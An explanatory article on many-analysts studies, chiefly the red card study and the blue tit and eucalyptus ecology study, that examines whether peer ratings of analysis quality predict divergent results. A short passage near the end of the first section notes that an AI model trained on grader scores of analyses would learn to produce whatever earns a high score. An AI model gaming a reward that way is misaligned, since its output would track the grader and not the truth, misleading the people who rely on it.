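# Peer ratings of analysis quality and divergent results in many-analysts studies

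## What many-analysts studies measure and how peers rate the analyses

In a many-analysts study, independent teams analyse the same data to answer the same question. The organisers then compare the answers, which often differ and sometimes point in opposite directions. In several of these studies, other researchers also rated the quality of each team's analysis. In most of those, the ratings did little to explain the differences in results, and highly rated teams did not agree with each other more closely than poorly rated ones did. A large study in finance is a partial exception.

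### One data set, many teams

Usually a single team analyses a data set and publishes a single result, so readers never learn what a different team would have found. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception from surgery. Two articles in the same journal used the same data to ask whether using a retrieval bag during keyhole removal of the appendix reduces infections. One reported that it does and the other that it does not. The teams had made different decisions about which patients to include, which outcomes to count and which covariates (other variables whose influence an analyst tries to remove) to adjust for. Aczel and colleagues consider both analyses reasonable.

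Each of those decisions was a fork, a point in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible. Four two-way forks in a row allow 16 different analyses, and real data sets involve far more than four forks.

A many-analysts study is designed to show where analysts' choices can differ. A lead team picks the data and the question, recruits the analysts and gives them the data with a codebook that explains the variables. Each team chooses its own method and sends back an estimate, its code and an account of what it did. Aczel and colleagues, who drew up guidance with a panel of 50 methodologists, recommend that teams keep their analyses to themselves until everyone has submitted a first report, and that the lead team not reveal which method it prefers or what result it expects. Without these rules, teams might agree only because of copying.

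One extra analyst can be enough to show that a conclusion is fragile, but measuring how widely results vary takes many more. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), 164 teams tested hypotheses about financial data, which took roughly 27 person-years of volunteer labour according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026). A multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results, needs fewer people but does not show which combinations experts would pick.

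The lead team typically reduces each analysis to one number, which makes the analyses comparable but loses a good deal of information. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* points out that readers can learn little from a single effect size about how strong a team thought its evidence was, or whether it thought the data suited the question.

### Effects, dispersion and deviation

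Many of the estimates in these studies are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 pupils in a group of 100 fail an exam, the odds of failing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 in another group of 100 fail, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Dividing the first group's odds by the second's gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means they are lower in the first group.

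Cohen's *d* suits outcomes on a continuous scale, such as exam marks. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If tutored pupils average 53 marks, the others 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.3. Multiplying *d* by π/√3, about 1.81, gives the approximate natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so a *d* of 0.10 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2. Silberzahn and colleagues had to make such conversions because some of their teams reported in other units.

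Analysts' results cannot always be converted to the same units. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* reviewed many-analysts studies in the social sciences and found only three that supplied effect sizes and standard errors in the same units for every analyst. It had to exclude five others, including a brain-imaging study whose main outcome was a yes-or-no judgment on each hypothesis.

In a hypothetical many-analysts study, five teams estimate how a tutoring course changes pupils' odds of passing an exam, and several peers rate each team's method from 0 to 100.

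| Team | Odds ratio | Deviation from the average | Average peer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 70 |
| C | 1.3 | 0.0 | 80 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.2 | 70 |
| E | 1.8 | 0.5 | 40 |

The average odds ratio is 1.3. A team's deviation is how far its estimate is from that average in either direction, so Teams A and E have the same deviation even though A found that tutoring hurts and E found the largest benefit. Dispersion is the spread of all the estimates. A common measure is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, which here is 0.4 (from 1.1 to 1.5).

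An extreme result affects the two measures differently. If Team E had reported 4.3 instead of 1.8, the interquartile range would still be 0.4, but the average would rise to 1.8. Team C's deviation would then go from zero to 0.5 with no change in its own result, because a team's deviation also depends on the other teams' results.

Statisticians usually take logarithms of odds ratios before averaging them, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally strong effects in opposite directions. In *Same data, different analysts*, a study of two ecological data sets, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) gave more precise estimates more weight when averaging, then measured how far each team's estimate was from that average.

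Researchers normally report the standard error, which describes how much an estimate might vary from one random sample to another. In a many-analysts study, every team starts from the same sample, so the dispersion in their estimates comes from differences between researchers. Menkveld and colleagues call this dispersion the nonstandard error.

### How peers rate an analysis

A peer rating is a score that another researcher or an AI reviewer gives to the quality of a team's analysis. Organisers have collected these scores in different ways, which affects what readers can conclude from them.

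In the red card study, the analysts themselves rated the analyses. They knew the data well, but each had already chosen how to handle the same decisions, and raters may favour choices that resemble their own. Gould and colleagues recruited separate reviewers, none of whom rated analyses of a data set they had analysed.

It also matters whether raters know the results. Raters who see a strange estimate may mark down the method that produced it, and ratings would then correlate with results for reasons that have little to do with the method's quality. Silberzahn and colleagues removed the results for one round of ratings, but raters knew them in a later round. Gould and colleagues asked reviewers to rate only the methods but also gave them the data and code, so a determined reviewer could have worked out the results.

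Rating scales range from a few points to a hundred. Red card analysts first rated their confidence that an approach was suitable on a 7-point scale, and later used 5-point scales. The ecology reviewers used a scale from 0 to 100, with written descriptions at five points. A score of 75 meant that the analysis was imperfect but the necessary changes would probably not alter the outcome dramatically, and 50 meant that it had a flaw likely to produce an unreliable or overconfident estimate. These descriptions make the rating close to a prediction about the result, which gives more reason to compare ratings with results.

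Each analysis had few raters in every study. The average was about five in the first red card round and between two and three in the later one, and the ecology study had at least four per analysis. With so few raters, one harsh reviewer can change a team's average substantially.

That is why researchers check inter-rater reliability, which describes how far different raters give the same analysis the same score. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means full agreement. Gould and colleagues used a version called Krippendorff's alpha:

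α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can fall below 0 when raters disagree more than chance predicts. It can also be low when reviewers rank the analyses identically but one scores more generously. If one reviewer gives three analyses 50, 60 and 70, and another gives them 70, 80 and 90, alpha calculated from squared differences is exactly 0, because the average squared difference between the two reviewers' scores equals that between pairs drawn at random from all six scores. Rons and Spruyt (2013), in *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results*, studied ratings of research teams at two Belgian universities and found that differences in how experts use a scale can substantially change the outcome. They recommend giving raters a uniform reference level. An analyst can also adjust for each reviewer's general severity afterwards, as Gould and colleagues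 did in their statistical model.

### Five questions in one

The question "Do ratings predict results?" combines at least five questions, and the same study can support a yes to one and a no to another.

Agreement among raters can be measured without looking at the analyses' results. But if a score mostly reflects who gave it, it cannot track those results closely. Statistical corrections for unreliable ratings exist, but they need a good estimate of how unreliable the ratings are.

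In the invented example, higher-rated analyses do not tend to give larger or smaller effects. The correlation between rating and odds ratio is zero, and Teams A and E, which share the lowest rating, have odds ratios at opposite ends of the range. A researcher who checked only this correlation would conclude that the ratings are unrelated to the results.

In the same five rows, though, the higher-rated teams lie closer to the average. Team C has the best rating and no deviation, while teams A and E have the worst ratings and the largest deviations. A correlation between rating and effect size cannot detect this pattern, because low-rated analyses above and below the average cancel out.

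Highly rated analyses can agree with each other and still be far from the overall average. If the three best-rated of ten teams all report an odds ratio of 1.8 and the other seven all report 1.2, the top three agree perfectly but are furthest from the overall average of 1.38. Menkveld and colleagues examined variation within groups of this kind and found smaller nonstandard errors for higher-rated research. The red card ratings show how much the choice of question can matter. Silberzahn and colleagues found no relation between those ratings and the size of the effect. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) revisited the same study in *One data set, many analysts*. They found that results became more similar as peer confidence rose, according to a later summary in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues, 2025).

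Finally, higher-rated teams might reach the same conclusion more often, where a conclusion is a verdict such as "the hypothesis is supported". Teams with similar estimates can reach different verdicts. In a study of immigration and support for social policies, 25% of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and 58% were not significant. Yet Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, found that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly all the estimates were close to zero, and small differences in their size and precision determined whether each one was significant. Teams with different estimates can also reach the same verdict. For example, teams with odds ratios of 1.1 and 1.8 may both answer "yes". Some researchers therefore compare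 verdicts directly. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a brain-imaging study, teams that were more confident in their own analysis skills reached more similar verdicts on hypotheses about the whole group of participants. However, the teams rated their own confidence, and peers might have judged them differently.

### The missing answer key

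None of these comparisons measures how close a team came to the truth, because in these studies nobody knows the truth, and the average is only the center of the teams' results. Agreement can be good evidence when people are unlikely to make the same mistake. In 1857, for example, the Royal Asiatic Society had four scholars separately translate an unseen Assyrian inscription, and their near-identical versions persuaded the society that scholars had deciphered the language correctly. But faults in a shared data set can affect every team's result. If the data lack an important variable, the teams may all be wrong by a similar amount.

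The average may combine answers to different questions. Kowall and colleagues asked 16 groups whether marital status influences heart disease and stroke, and the estimates for never-married compared with married people ranged from 0.72 to 1.31, where 1 again means no difference. Most of the low estimates came from groups that had looked, at least partly, at who was ill at a given moment. Groups that strictly followed people over time got estimates between 0.95 and 1.31. When one team changed only this feature and kept its definitions, covariates and regression method the same, its estimate moved from 0.76 to 1.10. Kowall and colleagues suggest that never-married people, especially men, are more likely to die after a heart attack and so to be missing from a snapshot of survivors. The groups had different estimands, which are the exact quantities that analyses set out to estimate. An average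 across all 16 groups mixes these quantities, so a group's estimate could match the average even if the group hadn't answered the intended question well.

The same gap appears when developers train AI systems to interpret data. In reinforcement learning, a model's output receives a numerical score called the reward, and training pushes the model to increase that score. For a sum, a program can set the reward by checking the output against the known answer. A judgement about what a messy data set shows may have no known answer, so the reward may have to come from a grader, a person or model that scores the output. Models already judge analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), a separate AI auditor screens analyses written by AI agents and removes those with clear methodological failures. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), OpenAI's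 GPT-5.6 Sol scores alternative analyses of published papers from 1 to 9 for how consequential they are. These scores filter and rank analyses and do not serve as a reward, but a developer could use similar ones that way. The model would then learn to produce whatever earns a high score, so it is important to know what expert ratings of analyses have tracked.

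## The red card study and its two rounds of ratings

The red card study tested whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. It used the career records of 2,053 footballers who played in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13. The data paired each player with every referee he had met in his career, for a total of 146,028 pairs, and gave the number of matches each pair shared and the number of red cards the player received from that referee. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs. The final scale ran from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark), so an odds ratio of 1.31 means that players with very dark skin had 31% higher odds of a red card than players with very light skin.

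Seventy-seven researchers expressed interest, 33 teams sent in a first analysis, and 29 teams with 61 analysts between them finished the project.

### Twenty-nine answers

Silberzahn and colleagues report odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The methods ranged from a rank correlation to Bayesian clustering, and the teams used 21 different sets of covariates. Every team accounted for the number of games, but player position was the only other covariate that more than half of them used.

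The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was for most teams. The interquartile range is only 0.18 (from 1.21 to 1.39). The two largest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, are far above the third largest (1.71), and both are very imprecise. Team 27's estimate of 2.93 had a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.11 to 78.66. The team's one-sentence summary in *Many Analysts, One Dataset*, a manuscript version of the article with its supplements, gives a ratio of 8.24 instead. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) pooled the teams' estimates into an odds ratio of 1.24. The standard deviation between analysts was 0.13 on the logarithmic scale, so a team one standard deviation below the average would have an odds ratio of about 1.09, and a team one above it about 1.41.

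The count of 20 against nine is also only a rough guide to what the teams found. Team 10's odds ratio of 1.03 counts as a significant positive effect because its interval ran from 1.01 to 1.05, while Team 27's 2.93 was not significant. Team 4 is among the 20 with an odds ratio of 1.21, yet it reported "no meaningful effect of skin tone" in its summary. For *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), three data scientists read the 29 reports and scored what each one concluded. They judged that 76% of the teams answered yes, compared with 69% by statistical significance.

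### Ratings of the first plans

After the first round of analysis, the coordinators sent all the teams the descriptions of the methods, with the results removed. Analysts saw the approaches in random order. For at least the first three, they wrote comments and rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that the approach was suitable. Each team received feedback from an average of 5.32 other teams, with a standard deviation of 2.87.

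Silberzahn and colleagues then compared teams that had received no rating below 4 with the rest. The median odds ratio was 1.31 among the higher-rated teams and 1.28 among the others. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the teams' estimates from their group's median, was 0.15 for the higher-rated teams and 0.12 for the others. The higher-rated teams thus found almost the same effect as the rest, and their estimates, if anything, varied slightly more. Results also differed little by expertise. The nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials had a median odds ratio of 1.39, against 1.30 for the other 20, and the median absolute deviation was 0.13 in both groups.

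However, peers rated the teams' initial plans, while the effects came from their final analyses. In between, the teams read the comments and each other's methods, and a number of them changed their approach. If a team received a 3 for a plan with an obvious flaw, then fixed the flaw and ended up with an odds ratio of 1.3, it would appear in the comparison as a poorly rated analysis with an ordinary result. The more the feedback improved the analyses, the more it would have weakened any link between the first ratings and the final effects.

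The cut-off causes a different problem, because a team with more raters is more likely to get at least one low score. If each rating independently had a 20% chance of falling below 4, a team with three raters would have a 51% chance of being in the higher-rated group, and a team with eight raters a 17% chance. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how many people rated each team.

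It is also unclear which question the raters had in mind. The survey asked whether an approach was suitable for "the research questions", and at that stage the project had two. The second was whether referees from countries with more skin-tone prejudice were especially likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Most of the analysts eventually judged the data inadequate for answering it. Some low ratings may therefore reflect doubts about the second question, which the odds ratios in the final comparison don't address.

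### The dispute over league and club

After the teams submitted their final reports, they could see each other's results and began to argue about them by e-mail. The leader of Team 10 reran some models and found that two covariates, the player's league and club, might explain why some teams had found no significant effect.

The data recorded each player's league and club only once, at the time of collection, but the red cards went back to his first professional match. A player who received his red cards in Spain and later moved to England would appear under his English club throughout. According to *Many Analysts, One Dataset*, the coordinators had warned the teams about league in the e-mail that accompanied the first-round feedback and had suggested the referee's country as a possible alternative. Ten teams still included league or club in their final models.

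The coordinators asked those ten teams to rerun their models without the two covariates, then let each team decide which version to keep. One co-author, D. Molden, strongly disagreed with giving them the choice. He pointed out that roughly 150 to 200 players per league moved each year, and he considered using these variables "a major analytic mistake, not a defensible analytic choice". Several teams kept the covariates. The article's table of final models lists league country for seven teams and club for four, though one of the seven had used the referee's country and mislabelled it.

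At least one team, Team 14, found a significant effect in its baseline model without club but no significant effect after adding club. It reported an odds ratio of 1.21, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.46.

The analysts had worked on the same data for months and still could not agree on whether adjusting for club was an error or a reasonable decision. A team that made this adjustment would therefore get a good or bad score depending on who rated it. The disagreement became serious only after the analysts had seen which results went with which choice.

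### Ratings by experts in each technique

The dispute led the coordinators to organise a second, more detailed round of ratings. They asked the analysts how familiar they were with each technique and gave each of them one to three approaches to assess, never their own team's. Common techniques had plenty of potential raters. Thirty-four analysts knew multiple regression well, but only three were as familiar with the Bayesian clustering method that Team 7 had used. Sixteen approaches had three expert raters and 13 had two.

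The coordinators had drawn up a list of seven possible statistical problems from the analysts' earlier comments. For example, an analysis might have excluded many cases unnecessarily or failed to account properly for the number of games. The experts used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how strongly they agreed that an approach had not dealt with each problem, so a higher issue score is worse. They used the same scale to rate how convinced they were by the approach overall. Everyone already knew the results when the experts gave these ratings.

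| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% interval as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue score and odds ratio | .06 | −.35 to .31 |
| Overall confidence and odds ratio | −.03 | −.39 to .60 |
| Issue score and overall confidence | −.75 | −.60 to −.86 |

The first two correlations are close to zero, but with only 29 teams, their intervals include moderate relationships in either direction. The interval around −.03 is oddly asymmetric. The standard formula for 29 pairs would give about −.39 to .34, and Silberzahn and colleagues do not explain how they calculated theirs, so the upper limit of .60 could be a misprint or come from another method.

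Two teams, with odds ratios of 2.88 and 2.93, account for about 80% of the variance in odds ratios across all 29 teams. If the coordinators correlated the raw odds ratios rather than their logarithms, as the article's wording suggests, these figures depend heavily on how the experts rated those two analyses. If both had scored one standard deviation below average on confidence, they alone would have lowered the correlation by about .24. The reported correlation of −.03 suggests that the experts did not rate both as especially poor, although the other teams' scores could have masked such ratings.

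The strong correlation of −.75 means that experts had more confidence in analyses in which they saw fewer problems. The same experts gave both scores on the same form, and the confidence question asked whether the approach had successfully addressed most of the potential statistical concerns, which is close to asking for a summary of the previous answers. An expert who misjudged an analysis would probably have misjudged it on both scales. The correlation is therefore evidence that the experts' two scores were consistent with each other, but not that the scores were right or that a different expert would have given similar ones.

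The article reports no inter-rater reliability for either round, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed on which analyses were good and those analyses gave the same range of effects as the rest, or whether the experts disagreed and their average ratings were mostly noise.

Both correlations relate ratings to the size of the odds ratio, so they would miss a pattern in which poorly rated teams' estimates were far from the centre in both directions. The only figures in the article relevant to such a pattern are the two median absolute deviations from the first round, and extreme results hardly affect that measure or the interquartile range. Silberzahn and colleagues conclude that, by both measures of quality, the results of highly rated approaches varied as much as the others, but they report no comparison of spreads for the second round.

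### Did the teams answer the same question?

In a 2021 critique, Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, sociologists at LMU Munich, attributed much of the spread in results to an unclear research question. They identified at least four readings of it in the teams' reports. Some teams took the question literally and compared the red card rates of dark-skinned and light-skinned players, which requires no covariates. Most wanted to know whether referees discriminate, so they tried to remove the influence of other factors, such as a player's usual position. Others looked for the set of variables that best predicted red cards and checked whether skin tone was among them. A few deliberately chose unusual methods to add something new to the pool of results.

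The coordinators' materials can be read in more than one way. The project description in *Many Analysts, One Dataset* warns that the data cannot identify causal relations, but its background section is largely about racial bias in sport. The teams' summaries differ in the same way. Team 1 wrote of "small amounts of referee bias", but added that unmeasured factors such as playing style had probably distorted the result. Team 2 described a correlation and said that readers should probably not interpret it causally.

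Auspurg and Brüderl could not sort all the teams by question, because most teams never stated one in their reports. Instead, they picked the discrimination reading and ran a multiverse analysis of 486 regressions, varying the covariates and how they entered the model. Every odds ratio was above 1. The median was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams.

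That contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Without the two extreme estimates, the teams' standard deviation falls from 0.45 to about 0.18. Auspurg and Brüderl also prepared the data once and used one type of regression, so their results would vary less than those of 29 teams who each started from scratch. They acknowledge that their approach leaves out coding errors and differences in data preparation. Still, among the ten teams they were certain had studied discrimination, the standard deviation was 0.10, well below 0.18, which fits their explanation.

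Clarifying the question had much less effect on whether results were statistically significant. Of the 486 regressions, 68% gave a significant effect, almost the same share as among the teams (69%). The estimates also fell into two clusters, around 1.2 and 1.3, and the most influential choice was whether to adjust for club. Auspurg and Brüderl were unsure whether to do so. Clubs may teach different styles of play, which is a reason to adjust, but a player's chance of joining a top club may depend on discrimination and on his ability to avoid red cards, which is a reason not to. They adjusted for club in some of the models to avoid making their results look artificially consistent.

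They also do not think the consistent answer is correct. The data do not include the exact minutes each player spent on the pitch or how often he committed fouls. They calculate that a missing factor only modestly related to skin tone and red cards would make the effect non-significant, and they consider it very likely that better data would show no racial bias in red cards.

They also argue that strict peer review would have filtered out the strangest analyses, since teams in the study were free to ignore their peers' feedback. The published ratings offer little support for this. If reviewers could reliably spot the analyses behind the extreme estimates, the experts should have had less confidence in those teams, and a correlation as close to zero as −.03 would be surprising. But the second-round experts were fellow participants working through a checklist, while a journal's reviewers can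 reject a paper outright.

If the critique is right about the question, raters had to decide what an analysis was supposed to estimate before they could judge whether its approach was suitable. A simple comparison without covariates could deserve the highest rating as a description of who gets red cards and a very low one as a test for discrimination. If two teams read the question differently, raters who accepted each team's reading could give both analyses a 7, and the odds ratios would still differ.

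Brian Nosek, the last author of the red card study, shared the critique on Twitter. He described it as a critique of "interpretations of" the original paper, according to Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research. In that paper, Silberzahn and colleagues had called the research question clear and seemingly straightforward to investigate. But they had also observed that the teams made many different assumptions when translating it into statistical models, which is close to what Auspurg and Brüderl say went wrong.

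## The ecology study and its independent reviewers

The red card study left open whether its raters agreed with each other and whether highly rated analyses lay closer to the average. Gould and colleagues tested both, using reviewers who had not themselves analysed the dataset behind the analyses they rated. Their paper is a registered report, so they planned the main tests in advance and a journal reviewed the plan before the results existed. The reviewers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and their ratings explained roughly 1% or less of the variation in how far effect sizes lay from the average.

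### Nestlings and seedlings

One of the two data sets comes from an experiment on blue tits, small woodland birds, in Wytham Wood in Oxfordshire. According to Gould and colleagues, field researchers moved chicks between nests a day or two after hatching, which enlarged some broods by about a quarter and shrank others by the same amount. They recorded the weight and leg length of 3,720 chicks at 14 days old. The analysts had to say how much competition with siblings influences nestlings' growth.

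The other data set comes from 351 plots at 18 sites in Victoria, Australia, where landowners had removed their livestock, hoping that eucalyptus trees would return without planting. The question was how grass cover influences seedling recruitment, the number of young trees that establish themselves.

In their abstract, Gould and colleagues report 174 teams, with 141 usable effects for the blue tits and 85 for the eucalyptus. In the results section, they report 173 teams, with 134 effects for the blue tits and 81 for the eucalyptus. They included 131 of the blue tit effects and 79 of the eucalyptus effects in the comparison of effect sizes. There are more effects than analyses because some teams submitted several.

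To compare the effects, they converted each one to a correlation coefficient *r* and then to a value called Zr:

Zr = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For weak relationships, Zr and *r* are almost the same. For example, the blue tit average Zr of −0.35 corresponds to an *r* of −0.34, meaning that chicks with more siblings tended to grow less.

The blue tit effects range from −1.55 to 0.38 with few gaps. Of the 131 effects, 118 are negative (93 significantly) and 13 are positive (two significantly). Most of the eucalyptus effects, by contrast, lie within 0.2 of zero, and their average is −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.03. Fifteen are significantly negative, 11 are significantly positive and 53 are not significant. A few are extreme outliers. The largest, at −4.47, corresponds to a correlation of −0.9997, and field data almost never produce one that strong.

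The teams' conclusions also varied. In 37 of the 74 blue tit conclusions, teams stated without qualification that competition reduces growth. In 27 they said so with reservations, and in the other ten they reported mixed effects or none. Teams reported no relationship in about half of the 63 eucalyptus conclusions, and the rest ranged from a clear negative effect to a clear positive one.

Part of the difference between the data sets may come from how much data the teams discarded. About three-quarters of the eucalyptus models used nearly all the plots, while half of the blue tit models left out at least 29% of the chicks. The three most negative eucalyptus outliers were exceptions, with sample sizes of 117, 90 and 18, because their teams analysed small subsets or, in one case, averaged the data within each site.

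The highest and lowest blue tit effects have another cause. Both came from one analyst, who used the same explanatory variables to model weight and leg length. Both models included the number of chicks just after the swap and the number at day 14, two counts with a correlation of 0.89. Separating the effects of two variables in a regression is difficult when they carry nearly the same information. In the weight model, the first count had a strong positive relationship with growth and the second a negative one, and in the leg model the signs were reversed. A reviewer who read only the methods could have noticed the overlap but would have had difficulty predicting the direction of each result.

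### How the reviewers worked

Gould and colleagues recruited 153 reviewers through the same channels as the analysts, including conferences, Twitter and the mailing lists of ecological societies. They planned for at least four reviewers per analysis. Blue tit analyses had three to five reviewers each (3.87 on average), and eucalyptus analyses had three to six (4.24 on average).

Each reviewer received a random selection of analyses and read them one at a time. The organisers balanced the order so that, where possible, every analysis came first for one reviewer, second for another and so on. Otherwise an analysis might have scored well only because everyone read it first, before becoming more critical.

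Reviewers scored each analysis from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was for the question, then placed it in one of four categories: publishable as is, publishable with minor revision, publishable with major revision, or deeply flawed and unpublishable. They were then asked for written comments on details such as model type, choice of variables and any excluded data. After rating their last analysis, reviewers saw all of their assigned methods sections together and could change their ratings. The new ratings overwrote the old ones, so nobody can check how much this comparison changed them.

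Despite the written descriptions of the scale and the chance to revise, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01 for the 0–100 scores and −0.14 for the categories, with both data sets combined. Alpha falls when some reviewers are harsher than others, so the reviewers may have agreed somewhat more about how to rank the analyses than these values suggest. Gould and colleagues also found that reviewers had not flagged some analyses that looked flawed to the organisers, and they suspect that some reviewers lacked expertise or care.

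### From an effect to a deviation score

In their main test, Gould and colleagues examined whether highly rated analyses gave results closer to the average. They first calculated how far each effect deviated from the weighted average for its data set.

Most deviations are small and a few are very large, so they are awkward to use in an ordinary regression. The researchers therefore applied a Box-Cox transformation, which turns a deviation *x* into (xᶫ − 1) ÷ L, where the software picks L to suit the data. The transformation pulls in the extreme values, but a larger deviation still has a higher score.

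They then fitted this model:

transformed deviation = intercept + b × rating + reviewer's baseline + residual

If reviewers can recognise analyses that will end up near the average, *b* should be negative. The reviewer's baseline is a random effect, meaning each reviewer gets a separate adjustment, which the model assumes comes from a bell-shaped distribution. This effect gives more weight to comparisons between analyses rated by the same reviewer, where it matters less how generously or harshly that reviewer marks.

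Each effect appears once for every reviewer who rated it, so Gould and colleagues had planned a second random effect to group the rows for each effect. According to *SM C*, the supplement with these models, those with both random effects failed to converge or gave unusable estimates because most reviewers had rated only a few analyses. The researchers therefore kept only the random effect for reviewers.

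That simplification probably makes the results look more precise than they are. The blue tit regression has 473 rows, but reviewers wrote only 240 blue tit reviews. The regression repeats a team's ratings for every effect the team submitted, so each rating counts about twice on average.

The researchers had also planned to give more precise deviation scores more weight, but they abandoned this when the most extreme eucalyptus outlier received nearly a hundred times the weight of any other effect.

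### What the ratings explained

| Data set | Rating | Coefficient | 95% interval | Variance explained by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue tit | Score, per point | −0.002 | −0.004 to 0 | 0.3% |
| Eucalyptus | Score, per point | −0.004 | −0.011 to 0 | 0.7% |
| Blue tit | Major revision | −0.19 | −0.42 to 0.04 | 0.7% for all categories |
| Blue tit | Minor revision | −0.19 | −0.42 to 0.04 | |
| Blue tit | Publishable as is | −0.13 | −0.39 to 0.12 | |
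| Eucalyptus | Major revision | 0.29 | −0.27 to 0.85 | 1% for all categories |
| Eucalyptus | Minor revision | 0.01 | −0.54 to 0.56 | |
| Eucalyptus | Publishable as is | 0.05 | −0.55 to 0.66 | |

Each category's coefficient compares that category with "deeply flawed and unpublishable". The upper limits of 0 in the top two rows are rounded. The *p*-values are 0.2 and 0.15, so both intervals must extend slightly above zero.

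Higher scores go with smaller deviations in both datasets, as expected, but the relationships are weak. An increase in score from 25 to 75 would lower the transformed deviation by about 0.1 for the blue tits and 0.2 for the eucalyptus, in each case about a fifth of the residual standard deviation (the typical scatter the model leaves unexplained). At the lower ends of the intervals, the same increase would lower it by about two-fifths of a standard deviation for the blue tits and half of one for the eucalyptus, so the data don't rule out a modest link. The categories are no more informative, and for eucalyptus all three coefficients have the wrong sign.

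If the reviewers' baselines are included, the models explain 9% of the variance for the blue tits and 12% to 13% for the eucalyptus. Deviation is a property of the analysis, so a reviewer's baseline is high when the analyses on that person's list happened to have unusual results. These percentages are therefore not evidence that some reviewers were better judges.

Gould and colleagues repeated the test using teams' predictions as the outcome. They asked teams to use their models to predict chick size or seedling numbers in three specified scenarios, then measured how far each prediction was from the average prediction. Only three of the six regressions on the 0–100 score in *SM C* produced usable estimates. One, for a blue tit scenario, had a coefficient of 0.0056 with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.011, which would mean that better-rated analyses made more unusual predictions. Gould and colleagues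 give this result no weight. The score explained less than 2% of the variance in that scenario, and one barely significant result is unsurprising with this many regressions.

Like the peer ratings, other features of the analyses failed to predict effect-size deviation. A measure of the distinctiveness of each team's choice of variables explained less than 1% of the variance in deviation for either data set. For the eucalyptus data, whether a team's model included random effects was no better a predictor.

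### Removing the analyses that reviewers disliked

Journals use peer review to reject papers and do not need to rank everything they accept. After seeing the results, Gould and colleagues examined this use of review by removing all effects from teams with at least one "unpublishable" rating, and then also those from teams with at least one "major revision" rating. For comparison, they tried dropping the two highest and two lowest effects in each data set, and keeping only teams in which someone claimed to be highly proficient or expert in statistics.

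The ecology study measured dispersion with τ², the variance among effects beyond what sampling error would normally produce. Across all analyses, τ² was 0.08 for the blue tit data and 0.27 for the eucalyptus data. The median across 31 recent meta-analyses, which combine separate studies, was 0.105.

| Effects included | Blue tit: number, average, τ² | Eucalyptus: number, average, τ² |
|---|---|---|
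| All | 131, −0.35, 0.08 | 79, −0.09, 0.27 |
| No "unpublishable" rating | 109, −0.36, 0.08 | 55, −0.02, 0.01 |
| No "unpublishable" or "major revision" rating | 32, −0.37, 0.14 | 13, −0.04, 0.03 |
| Four most extreme effects removed | 127, −0.36, 0.07 | 75, −0.03, 0.01 |
| Teams with a self-described expert | 89, −0.36, 0.09 | 34, −0.17, 0.58 |

Filtering by peer review did not narrow the blue tit results. The strictest filter removed three-quarters of the effects, and heterogeneity (τ²) increased, although the estimate from the remaining 32 effects is imprecise.

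For the eucalyptus, removing the "unpublishable" analyses cut τ² from 0.27 to 0.01, but this is weak evidence of the reviewers' success because nearly all of the original variance comes from one effect, −4.47. It lies 4.38 from the average, and 4.38 squared, divided by 79 effects, is about 0.24. Dropping the four most extreme effects had the same result as the reviewers' filter, and Gould and colleagues also attribute the drop in τ² to the loss of the major outlier.

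At least one reviewer evidently rejected the analysis behind that outlier. However, the filter removed 24 of the 79 effects, and removing 24 at random would have excluded the outlier about 30% of the time. One correct rejection is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can detect such cases.

Results also diverged among teams with a self-declared expert. For their 34 eucalyptus effects, τ² rose to 0.58, which is hard to explain unless the −4.47 effect was one of them.

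Gould and colleagues conclude that poor peer ratings explained little of the variation in results, but they urge caution because the reviewers agreed so little with one another. They do not rule out that bad analyses caused part of the spread, but they think low effort alone cannot explain it, since many teams submitted careful work and the organisers knew from experience that plausible models of these data give different answers. They also advise against treating any single analysis as a complete or reliable answer when many reasonable ones are possible.

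### Is distance from the average a fair test?

An analysis can be correct even if its result is far from the average. Suppose the true blue tit effect were −0.50. A sound analysis that found −0.50 would have a deviation of 0.15, while a flawed one that happened to find −0.35 would have a deviation of zero. A reviewer who rated both correctly would look like a poor judge in the regression. Teams could also choose to study weight or leg length, so some deviations may reflect a different estimand rather than a worse method.

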